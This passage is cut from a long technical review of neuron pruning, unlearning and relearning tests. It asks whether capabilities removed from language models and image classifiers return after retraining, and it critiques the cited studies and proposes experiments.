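In one DistilBERT run, the score for place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941 within two epochs of further training. Removing the neurons for people's names instead lowered the score for those names from 0.965 to 0.020, and it later returned to 0.947.

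Lo and colleagues then ranked the neurons again to see where the concept was now represented, calling those in the upper half of the ranking salient. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while the share of layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. They concluded that earlier layers had taken over representing the concept.

They also suspected that some neurons were "primed" to relearn it. For each neuron, they compared the five words that activated it most before and after retraining, using the cosine between the average word vectors. In DistilBERT, neurons that responded strongly to place names after retraining tended to have responded to similar words before. One originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it still did, but "Maltese" and "Malaysian" now activated it most.

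### How much of the recovery was takeover

Lo and colleagues don't say whether the zeroed weights stayed at zero during retraining. If they applied their binary mask only once, the optimiser could have changed the zeros. One of the paper's captions describes the pruned neurons as inactive after retraining, but the pseudocode checks whether a neuron that relearned the concept was among those pruned, which would be pointless if pruned neurons couldn't recover. The result may therefore include both remaining neurons taking over the concept and pruned neurons relearning it.

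The models could also learn the task directly from the retraining data, which contained 7,140 labelled place names. DistilBERT had originally learned the whole task from this data in three epochs, so getting back to 0.915 in two is not obviously faster than learning it the first time. Lo and colleagues didn't compare it with a DistilBERT that had never learned to pick out names, with the same neurons removed and the same two epochs of training. DistilGPT2 ended well above its starting score, which suggests that it hadn't finished learning when they pruned it. Without an unpruned model trained for the same eight extra epochs, it's impossible to say how much of DistilGPT2's gain was recovery.

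The random baseline is the biggest problem. If the ranking had found the neurons that DistilGPT2 needs for names, removing them should have lowered F1 more than removing the same number at random. Instead, F1 fell by 0.049 after concept pruning and by 0.224 after random pruning. The concept-pruned model therefore had less to recover, so the slower return after random pruning is not good evidence for Lo and colleagues' conclusion that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons. In the first two epochs, the randomly pruned model gained more (0.111 against 0.069).

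Lo and colleagues report no random baseline for DistilBERT, so its collapse to 0.034 may only show that the model can't work with half of its neurons at zero. Recognition of all names collapsed together, not just place names. The neurons also appear to be entries in the vector that DistilBERT passes between layers, rather than feed-forward neurons like those in the toy layer. That vector has 768 entries, which fits the paper's placement of neuron number 4148 in layer 5. Zeroing half of them would disrupt nearly everything the model does.

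The shift to earlier layers is weaker evidence than it seems. Saliency is a rank, so half of the surviving neurons count as salient no matter how weakly they respond to place names. Before pruning, the last two layers held 41% of the salient neurons. Removing those neurons left fewer in these layers to count the second time, so the earlier layers' share would have risen even if none of their neurons had changed.

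For DistilGPT2, two columns in the results are probably swapped. The unpruned model appears in two tables, and its last layer has 26% of the salient neurons in the first but 7% in the second. In the first table, the unpruned model's percentages match whole-number counts out of 1,300, and the retrained model's match counts out of 2,700, although the retrained model should have fewer neurons to count. With the columns corrected, the last layer's share rose from 8% to 26% after retraining, and it also rose in GPT-2, from 0.8% to 11.2%. If this is right, only DistilBERT shows the shift away from the last layer.

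The link with similar concepts is also uncertain, as Lo and colleagues acknowledge. After retraining, most neurons in DistilGPT2 responded to words similar to those they had responded to before, whether or not they had relearned place names. In the test with people's names, neurons in DistilBERT's last two layers responded most strongly to those names after retraining, but these layers also had the lowest average similarity to their earlier state, 0.11 and 0.04. If neurons needed priming to take over a concept, these layers should have had high similarity.

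The experiment shows that a model with half of its neurons zeroed can quickly relearn a task from labelled data, but we can't tell from it whether the model had kept any knowledge of place names, or which neurons brought the ability back.

### Recovery after structural deletion

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted whole transformer blocks from four open models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the blocks that changed their input least. Because these blocks were deleted, they could not regrow in place. The researchers then trained the pruned models with LoRA on equal amounts of six kinds of data. The unpruned model had written most of the answers in that data.

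The table gives scores as a percentage of the unpruned model's score. Function calling means writing a correct request to an external program. The maths problems are at school level.

| Model | Blocks deleted | Function calling: after deletion | After 1M tokens | After 4.48M tokens | Maths: after deletion | After 1M tokens | After 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 7% | 38% | 58% |
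| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 54% | 62% | 0% | 21% | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 93% | 77% | 6% | 15% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 21% | 37% |

Only about a sixth of the training data, roughly 170,000 tokens, was for function calling, yet this was enough to restore the capability almost completely in three of the four models. Maths had the same share of the data but returned much more slowly. In every model, the difference between the two scores is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 10 percentage points for each capability.

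A certifier who stops a relearning test too early could also mistake a slowly recovering capability for a lost one. Dhoka and colleagues fitted recovery curves to runs of 30,000 to 300,000 tokens. The curves levelled off early for Qwen and SmolLM2, predicting that Qwen would regain at most 10% of its original maths score and SmolLM2 at most 4%. With 4.48 million tokens, the models reached 29% and 34%.

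Which surviving parameters were trained also mattered. With 1 million tokens, training only the last three blocks worked about as well as LoRA on all blocks for Llama, but gave average scores 5 to 18 points lower than LoRA for the other three models. This suggests that the remaining parameters best able to replace the deleted function are often not at the end of the network, though the two methods also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate.

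Restoring the general quality of a heavily pruned model takes far more training. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) showed that pruning a large model and training it further produces a good small model with relatively little compute. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduced the Minitron models, including an 8-billion-parameter model pruned from a 15-billion-parameter one. It was retrained with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the original's output probabilities, and this took 40 times fewer tokens than training an earlier 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer.

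*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and halved its size. Making the layers narrower gave better accuracy than removing layers. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which adapts the recipe to a Polish model, reports that Minitron's retraining uses less than 3% of the original training data. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 3% is still 30 billion, several thousand times more than Dhoka and colleagues used.

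*P² Law* (2024) gives a formula for the loss after a given amount of retraining, based on experiments with pruned Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. The formula helps developers plan compression runs, but it is less useful for judging the removal of a capability, because overall loss hides differences as large as the one between function calling and maths.

### Lost knowledge or lost coherence

Part of what a model regains after pruning may be the ability to give a proper answer. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and feed-forward neurons from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At 30% pruning, the larger model's instruction-following score fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly and was still over half its original level at 50% pruning.

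Salim and colleagues then retrained pruned models on 1.5 million tokens of maths problems, general instructions or both. General instructions helped more than maths problems, even on the maths test. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of a skill is a failure to respond coherently. But general instructions raised the average score by only 0.010 and maths problems by only 0.005, with a single run for each setting. Dhoka and colleagues got much larger gains from fewer tokens, so a token count is hard to interpret without knowing the type of deletion and the training data.

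Siam and colleagues measured how often a model repeats itself without stopping, a particularly visible kind of incoherence. They deleted 35% of the feed-forward neurons from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.9%. After the deletion, 99.6% of its answers ended in endless repetition, often after a correct solution. Fine-tuning on 7,500 problems raised accuracy to 73.8% and cut the share of repetitive answers to 18%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter code model, the share fell from 92% to 1.5%.

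A tester can first fine-tune the edited model on unrelated instructions. If the removed capability comes back, the removal mostly damaged the model's ability to answer.

In one image-classification experiment, retraining didn't restore the lost accuracy, probably because removing neurons had made the networks untrainable. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after losing the neurons with the largest weights, and were still there after 20 epochs of retraining. Networks that lost neurons from any other weight range recovered. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and an untrained ResNet learns to do much better than that in 20 epochs. The removal may have blocked the signal through some layer.

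### What this says about a narrow capability

These results make it likely that a skill can return with little further training after a deletion that wasn't aimed at it. Dhoka and colleagues deleted blocks that seemed to matter little, and function calling collapsed because it is fragile, not because those blocks contained it. Most of the parameters that implement it may have survived in the remaining blocks. An engineer who removes a capability tries to delete exactly those parameters, which should leave the rest of the model with more to relearn.

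In the closest experiment so far, Siam and colleagues deleted the neurons *most* specific to the target skill. Performance on question answering and dialogue stayed relatively stable, but they report no fine-tuning afterward. Repeating the deletion and then retraining the model would be one of the more useful experiments on this subject, and it would run on a single graphics card.

None of the recovery studies includes a reference model either. A small model that had never seen a function call might also learn to write one from 170,000 tokens. In Dhoka's experiment, the intact model also wrote the answers in the training data. Many recipients of an open model would have only the edited version and would need another source of good examples.

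### Finding the right neurons

If takeover is easy when a removal misses the machinery, then the method for choosing neurons matters as much as the deletion itself. Pochinkov and Schoots use a simple ratio. With $z_n(d)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on example $d$, its importance for a dataset $D$ is the average size of its activation, and its score compares the forget set $D_f$ with the retain set $D_r$:

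$$I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,\qquad \text{score}(n)=\frac{I(D_f,n)}{I(D_r,n)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6 and is removed early. One that averages 0.9 on both kinds of text scores about 1 and is kept, even though it is more active on code than the first.

How selectively pruning removes a capability depends on the model and the capability. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons reduced accuracy on code by up to 59.6 percentage points more than accuracy on general text, while pruning neurons in the attention heads produced a gap of at most 28.4 points. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest gap was about 46 points for both kinds of neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which OPT used in training and Pythia didn't, makes feed-forward neurons more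 specialised. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea that some models are easier to edit than others. Its experiments applied the same three unlearning algorithms to different models, using the same data. Models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

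Even with a good score on both datasets, the removed neurons may only have prepared the knowledge for output rather than held it. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this possibility when they ask whether their pruning removes the principles of coding or just the ability to handle text that looks like code.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested the distinction between storing a fact and expressing it. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sports associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They compared different ways of choosing which parameters to fine-tune, keeping the number of parameters about the same. Output tracing selects the components that most affect the final answer. For fact lookup, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then edited the feed-forward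 layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

After the edit, they retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Probes showed that the early layers of the models edited by output tracing still represented the true sport almost perfectly, so retraining only had to reconnect it to the output.

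The difference between methods appeared on only one task. On a second set of facts, nothing returned under any method. The first task had only three sports, so guessing would get about a third of the answers right. If the 20% is an accuracy, many of these models were probably still giving the false answer from the edit, which isn't the same as having no information. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the chosen weights and didn't delete them, so whether deleting fact-lookup neurons would slow relearning as much is still unknown.

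Localisation methods are hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing one method with another only shows whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the facts in known places. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights in most of the network.

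Boglioni and colleagues then ran current unlearning methods and compared the weights each method targeted with those that held the facts. The methods suppressed the answers well but targeted the weights very imprecisely, and attacks designed to recover the facts often succeeded. When the researchers applied a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the facts thoroughly and the attacks did much worse.

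This is the best evidence so far that better localisation would make removal last longer. But it is an ideal case, because training had confined the facts to those weights from the start. The weights were also scattered single entries, which an engineer can zero but not delete. Someone who wants to delete neurons from an ordinary model doesn't know in advance which ones hold the facts, and the earlier work that Boglioni and colleagues cite gives little reason to trust methods for finding them. One study found that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts, so deleting those neurons would damage much else.

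## Fine-tuning, rewinding or re-initialising the weights that remain

Deleting neurons also damages abilities that the model should keep, so engineers normally retrain the model afterwards. They can start retraining with the remaining weights at their final values, at values from earlier in training, or at new random values. The choice affects how much of the removed capability those weights still contain.

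### Where retraining starts

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) defines three of the options. Suppose a network trains for $T$ epochs. Let $W_g$ be its weights after epoch $g$, and let $m$ be the pruning mask, which is 1 for each weight kept and 0 for each weight removed. Retraining lasts $t$ epochs.

Fine-tuning starts from the final weights, $W_T\odot m$, and uses the low learning rate from the end of training. Weight rewinding starts from $W_{T-t}\odot m$, the values the surviving weights had $t$ epochs before the end, and repeats the original learning-rate schedule from that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights but repeats that same part of the schedule. Re-initialisation replaces the surviving weights with new random values.

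One of their networks, the image classifier ResNet-56, trained for 182 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 91 epochs, 0.01 for the next 45 and 0.001 for the rest. Retraining for 91 epochs would then look like this:

| Method | Surviving weights start from | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Epoch 182 | 0.001 throughout |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Epoch 182 | 0.01, then 0.001 |
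| Weight rewinding | Epoch 91 | 0.01, then 0.001 |

Re-initialisation would normally need the full 182 epochs of training. It also differs from rewinding to epoch 0, which restores the random weights the network started with.

### The lottery-ticket procedure

Weight rewinding comes from research on a different question. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, published in 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well on its own. They looked for it as follows:

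1. Initialise a network at random and save the values, $W_0$.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, for instance the smallest 20%, and record the mask.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $W_0$.
5. Train the pruned network. To make it smaller still, return to step 3.

A pruned network is a "winning ticket" if it becomes as accurate as the full network in no more training steps. In small image classifiers, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. The same pruned networks did worse when their weights started from new random values, so the tickets depended on the original starting values as well as on which weights were kept.

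In larger networks, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values $W_0$ often failed. Frankle and colleagues then reset them to a checkpoint from early in training, which worked much better. Renda and colleagues confirm that accuracy drops when scattered weights are pruned and the rest are rewound too close to the start of training. Some of what makes these pruned networks trainable therefore forms early in training.

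### Which start repairs a pruned network best

Renda and colleagues compared the methods on three image classifiers and a translation model. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning whenever retraining took between 25% and 90% of the original training time, and most of the gain came within the first half. Learning-rate rewinding did as well as weight rewinding or slightly better. When they repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained, a ResNet-50 kept its original accuracy of about 76% on ImageNet with only 17% of its weights. Reaching 17% takes eight rounds, so if every round lasts as long as the original training, the whole process takes nine times as long as training the network once.

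In *Reproducibility Study*, Mikler (2021) rebuilt Renda and colleagues' experiments from their paper's description, without looking at their code. He pruned 89.3% of the weights of a ResNet-110 at once. The unpruned network scored 94.29% on CIFAR-10, and the pruned one reached 93.74% with learning-rate rewinding, 93.73% with weight rewinding and 93.32% with fine-tuning. He didn't repeat the ImageNet or translation experiments. In a much wider network that Renda and colleagues hadn't tested, learning-rate rewinding lost accuracy even when he removed few weights, and the losses added up over repeated rounds of pruning. Mikler suspects that large networks overtrain and that their final weights are then a poor starting point for retraining.

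The differences are smaller still when engineers remove whole filters or neurons, which is called structured pruning. Liu, Sun and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, also from 2019, that fine-tuning a network pruned this way gives no better accuracy than training the same smaller architecture from scratch. Renda and colleagues similarly found that, after structured pruning, rewinding to the beginning did not reduce accuracy and the two kinds of rewinding performed about equally.

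An engineer who deletes whole neurons could therefore re-initialise all the remaining weights without losing accuracy, at least in image classifiers and with enough training. For a language model, that much training is usually too expensive. The Minitron models needed little retraining because their remaining weights already encoded most of the necessary knowledge. Keeping the old weights may also reduce the training needed to restore the removed capability.

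### What the mask and the signs preserve

Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values at an earlier checkpoint, but engineers usually choose the mask at the end of training. Renda and colleagues call the mask a valuable output of pruning because rewound networks perform so well even though most of their training has been undone.

A mask can carry information learned after a checkpoint back to that checkpoint. Suppose, for example, that a model outputs the sum of two weights, $a+b$, which are 0.5 and −0.5 at the checkpoint, so the output is 0. The model then learns a fact whose answer is either +1 or −1. Both weights get the same gradient, so they move by the same amount.

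| | The answer is +1 | The answer is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| $(a,b)$ at the checkpoint | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| $(a,b)$ after training | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Survivor after removing the smaller weight | $a$ | $b$ |
| Output after rewinding | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The rewound model favours the right answer before any retraining, even though its only remaining weight has the value it had before the model learned the fact. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, but here it is one bit. Deleting the pruned weight doesn't remove that information, because it lies in which weight is left.

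A mask made to remove a capability would take out the more important weight. In the example, the output would then be −0.5 when the correct answer is +1, and 0.5 when it is −1. The model would lean towards the wrong answer, but anyone who knew the procedure could still work out the right one.

Experiments on image classifiers show that masks carry useful information. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues applied masks to untrained networks. Without any training afterwards, the networks reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. They also found that lottery tickets still trained well with new values if each surviving weight kept its original sign. Re-initialisation should therefore draw new signs as well as new sizes, as standard random methods do.

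In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), Paul, Chen and colleagues concluded that the mask identifies a set of directions that leads back to the region of good solutions where the previous round of training ended. They inferred this partly from straight paths of low error between successive solutions. Training from the rewound weights returned to the region where the previous round ended, even after strong disturbances early on.

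There is a limit to how much a mask can hold. If it keeps a share $p$ of $N$ items, it carries at most about

$$N\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}$$

The pruning mask, which records which weights were kept, can hold about 2 megabytes of information for the ResNet-50 with 17% of its 25.5 million weights left. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, and a mask that deletes 2% of them can hold at most about 50,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. That could in principle encode the answers to 25,000 four-option questions, though there is no reason to think that a mask would store answers so efficiently.

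Re-initialising all the remaining weights as well lowers the limit on retained information much further. Neurons with fresh random weights are interchangeable, so only the number left in each layer matters. For Llama's 32 layers, those numbers carry at most about 430 bits. The pruned architecture therefore retains little information, which may be why training from scratch works so well after structured pruning.

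No one seems to have measured how much a mask helps a removed capability return. An engineer could rule this effect out by choosing the neurons from their activations at the checkpoint instead of at the end of training. The mask would then contain nothing the model learned later, although it would still depend on the texts in the forget set.

### Rewinding past a capability

Most results so far come from people who wanted to preserve accuracy. No one has tested rewinding as a way to remove a capability, so any conclusions about removal are inferences from those results.

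Suppose a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and keeps the checkpoint from step 40,000. To remove a capability, the developer deletes the neurons behind it, rewinds the remaining weights to their values at that checkpoint, and repeats the last 60,000 steps. The repeated training must leave out the forget data, or the model will learn the capability again.

| The capability begins to form at | Learning still in the rewound weights | Learning erased |
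|---|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 30,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
| Step 40,000 | None, apart from what the mask carries | 60,000 steps |
| Step 70,000 | None, apart from what the mask carries | 30,000 steps |

If the capability began to form at step 10,000, rewinding the remaining weights to a later step erases only the refinement after that step. The weights may still contain an early version of the capability, which a relearning test would probably detect.

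In the other two cases, the whole checkpoint predates the capability, so the engineer only needs to continue training it on clean data. Deleting neurons would only add a mask that might carry information back. For a capability that began at step 70,000, a checkpoint from just before then would also save nearly 30,000 steps of retraining. This situation is realistic when a developer added the capability in a separate late stage, such as fine-tuning on code.

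Large language models usually learn from a mixture that stays similar for most of the training run, so a capability begins to form almost immediately. Roland and colleagues' compute ratio expresses a model's loss as the share of the baseline's training that would produce it. A checkpoint taken after 40% of the training steps therefore has a ratio of 0.4 on every kind of data, including the forget set. Continuing from that checkpoint saves 40% of the training compute, but it also keeps 40% of the training on the unwanted capability. A checkpoint at 5% keeps little of the capability but saves almost no compute.

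Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when they return to checkpoints between 10% and 75% of the way through training. With an even mixture, those checkpoints have compute ratios of 0.10 to 0.75 on the forget data. Deleting neurons should lower the ratio, but how much depends on whether the right neurons are deleted.

It can also be hard to tell when a capability began, because accuracy may start to improve long after the loss does. It is safer to run a relearning test on the checkpoint before relying on it. An even earlier checkpoint is an imperfect reference for this test, because it is worse at everything and may learn more slowly for that reason alone.

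Learning-rate rewinding is harder to assess. It starts from the final weights, so it doesn't reliably erase anything. Its larger steps could overwrite leftover traces of the capability, but if the retain set contains related material, they could also help the surviving neurons learn the lost function.

### Re-initialising only some of the weights

Several unlearning methods re-initialise part of the network and then train on the retain set. Their developers usually test them on image classifiers and compare the results with those of a retrained model. They report accuracy and the success rate of membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular example.

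Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, score each weight by its size times its gradient, once on the forget set and once on the retain set. They subtract the second score from the first and select the neurons with the largest differences, up to 30% of all weights. They give only these neurons new values and further training, and freeze the rest.

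Lee, Shin and colleagues, in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, choose differently. For each weight, they approximate its gradients on the forget set and on the full training set by two bell curves, $p_F$ and $p_D$, and calculate the overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\int \min\big(p_F(g),\,p_D(g)\big)\,dg$$

One method re-initialises the weights with the highest overlap, usually 30% or 40% of each layer, and then trains the whole network on the retain set.

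RELOAD, a method from Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, works even after the developer has deleted the forget data. The developer keeps the total gradient from the end of training, $g_D$, and later subtracts the gradient on the retain set, $g_R$. The difference is the gradient on the forget set. RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set, re-initialises the weights with the lowest values of

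$$\frac{|g_D-g_R|+\epsilon}{|g_D|+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and trains on the retain set.

All the results below are for ResNet-18. The time is a share of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

| Method | What it removes | Accuracy on the forget set | Retrained model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues | Random 12.5% of CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 63% |
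| Lee and colleagues | Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 35% |
| Lee and colleagues | One of ten classes | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| RELOAD | Random 10% of CIFAR-100 | Within 0.3 points | 74.9% | 12% |

Most of these tests have little to do with removing a capability, because a model that never saw the random forget images still classifies most of them correctly, having learned the classes from other images. Removing a whole class is closer to removing a capability. In that test, ordinary training on the retain set left 71% accuracy on the forgotten class, while re-initialising the overlapping weights before training reduced it to zero.

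Zero accuracy on a forgotten class is still weak evidence that the model has lost what it learned about it. Lee and colleagues also tested an older method that re-initialises only the last few layers and freezes the rest. It scored zero on the forgotten class, even though the earlier layers kept values learned partly from images of that class. A tester could probably restore the class by training new final layers. None of the three papers appears to include a relearning test on forget data, so it is unknown whether their methods would resist relearning better.

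### Which weights to re-initialise

Two of these methods take nearly opposite approaches to weights that the retained data also relies on. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues spare them, because resetting them also harms performance on the retained images. Their method ended 0.6 points below the retrained model on test images, compared with 2.6 points for a version that selected weights using only the forget set. Lee and colleagues reset the shared weights first, because training on the retain set could otherwise restore through them what the model was supposed to forget.

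After removing a class, Lee and colleagues tracked the average gap between the unlearned and retrained models, a measure that combines forget accuracy with three membership inference attacks. The gap grew during training on the retain set when they had reset random weights, the largest weights, or the weights that mattered more to the forget set than to the retain set. It stayed small only when they had reset the weights with the highest overlap. They interpret a growing gap as the influence of the forgotten data returning, although the gap could also grow because the model changes in some other way.

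The method's durability came with lower test accuracy, at 80.8% compared with 84.9% for the retrained model. The method was also less durable when the forget set was a random sample of images or 100 images from one class. In those cases, the gap grew for the highest-overlap weights as well, probably because similar images remained in the retain set. The same problem seems likely when a model should lose one capability but keep similar ones, such as losing the ability to write Python but keeping its other programming languages.

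How the scores are combined also matters. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also tried dividing the forget score by the retain score. The model then classified 90.2% of the forget images correctly, compared with 86.3% for the retrained model, so it still retained some information about them. They suspect that a ratio favours neurons with tiny retain scores, even if these neurons hardly matter to the forget set. Pochinkov and Schoots also rank neurons by a ratio, but one based on activations. An engineer who follows their method could compare ranking by ratio with ranking by difference before deleting any neurons.

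RELOAD's score has a similar weakness. It gives a low value to a weight that the forget data never uses, because the weight's gradient on that data is near zero, whereas Newatia and colleagues reason that a low value marks a weight that already fits the forget data well. The good results may be due as much to the retraining as to the score. For CIFAR-100, the retraining used a learning rate of 0.33, more than three times the 0.1 of the original training, and steps that large can overwrite much of a network whichever weights the engineer resets.

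Re-initialisation does seem to help remove a capability. Newatia and colleagues removed the digit 8 from a classifier of house numbers and examined the model after each step. It still labelled an 8 correctly after the step that raised the loss, but labelled the same image a 2 after re-initialisation. In a separate run, re-initialisation made the model give every image the same label, and training on the retain set then restored the other digits but not the 8.

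They also applied RELOAD to Llama-2-7B-Chat after it had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors. Removing two of the authors took eight minutes. A statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never learned about those two ($p=0.40$), and the score for general usefulness rose slightly. When they removed 10 or 20 authors, the model still passed the test for forgetting, but its usefulness score fell sharply.

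In the run to remove facts about two authors, RELOAD reset the selected weights to zero instead of random values. These weights were scattered entries in the gate matrices, so most of them would receive gradients in further training and could become nonzero again. The model had also learned these facts in a short fine-tuning run, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

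### An experiment on starting values

Unlike a deleted neuron, a re-initialised one gives the model spare capacity for relearning. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the remaining neurons would relearn the removed capability without it.

A direct comparison would be possible with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many checkpoints from the training run. Researchers would excise the same neurons from several copies, and then repair each copy on equal amounts of retain data from a different start:

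| Start of the surviving weights | Expected recovery in a relearning test |
|---|---|
| Final values, low learning rate | Fastest |
| Final values, original learning-rate schedule | Uncertain |
| Checkpoint values, neurons chosen at the end of training | Slower the earlier the checkpoint |
| Checkpoint values, same number of random neurons removed per layer | Shows how much the choice of neurons matters |
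| New random values | Slowest, but with the most damage to other abilities |

How to interpret the two versions with checkpoint values depends on whether the capability had begun to form at the checkpoint. If it had, removing the right neurons should slow relearning compared with removing random ones. If it had not, faster relearning after removing the chosen neurons would suggest that the mask had carried information back. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the comparison at several checkpoints, including one from before the capability began to form.

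## Changing the remaining weights to slow relearning

Besides choosing where retraining starts, an engineer can change the remaining weights to make a removed capability harder to restore. The two main findings on how to do this seem to conflict. In small image classifiers, relearning was harder the further unlearning had moved the weights, whereas in a language model, forgetting lasted mostly when it hardly affected anything else.

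### Forgotten images that return by themselves

Siddiqui and colleagues used models small enough to retrain without the forgotten data, which gave them a reference model to compare each unlearning method against. In their main experiment, a ResNet-18 had to forget 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10. A network can classify most pictures without having trained on them, so they chose atypical ones, which it tends to get right only if it has trained on them. The reference model labelled slightly under half of these correctly.

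Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy to around 50%. SCRUB trains the model to produce outputs on the forget set that differ from its original ones, Circuit Breakers does the same with activations, and random relabelling trains on wrong labels. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures still rose to nearly 100%. The reference model's accuracy did not change under the same training, so the other models can't have learned the answers from the retained pictures.

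The same thing happened with atypical pictures from all ten classes. Fine-tuning on new pictures of the same kind had a weaker effect, so the effect depends partly on retraining on data the model has already learned. A simple membership inference attack did not reveal the problem. It was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference model, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

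This bears out Lee and colleagues' concern that training on the retain set can restore what a model was supposed to forget.

### Distance and barriers between models

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which models relearn. With $\theta_P$ for the original weights and $\theta_U$ for the weights after unlearning, the weight distance is

$$d=\lVert\theta_U-\theta_P\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{U,i}-\theta_{P,i})^2}$$

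The methods whose forgetting didn't last had changed the weights only slightly. Two others changed them more and resisted relearning better. Both fine-tune on the retain set. One, known as catastrophic forgetting, adds weight decay, and the other adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Fine-tuning without either penalty didn't unlearn the pictures at all.

Linear mode connectivity asks what happens on the straight line between the two models. A mix of their weights, $\theta(t)=(1-t)\theta_P+t\theta_U$, has some loss $L$ for each $t$ between 0 and 1, and the barrier is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

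$$B=\max_{t}\Big[L(\theta(t))-(1-t)L(\theta_P)-tL(\theta_U)\Big]$$

Two models are linearly connected if $B$ is close to zero. SCRUB's model was linearly connected to the original, but the retrained model and the models from the two methods with penalties were not.

The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the size of the loss barrier between the two models, though the comparison isn't settled. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) deliberately builds a barrier by raising the loss halfway between the models. Its barrier was larger than those of the other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved the weights far, but on CIFAR-100 it resisted well.

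Neither a large weight distance nor a barrier proves that a capability is gone. Suppose neurons A and C in the toy layer are exchanged, so that each takes the other's place in the matrices. The weights move a distance of 6, compared with about 5.2 for zeroing C, yet every output stays the same. There is also a barrier, because halfway between the original and exchanged weights, the layer outputs (30, 7.5) for the input (1, 3) instead of (37, 11). Unlearning doesn't normally reorder neurons, but a developer who needed a certain distance to pass an audit could reorder them in seconds.

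Distance is also a poor measure of excision. Deleting 2% of the neurons, counted as zeros, moves the weights by only about 14% of their total length if those neurons are of average size, even though the deleted values are gone. Siddiqui and colleagues found their correlation among methods that keep every weight in the model.

### Paths to a retrained model

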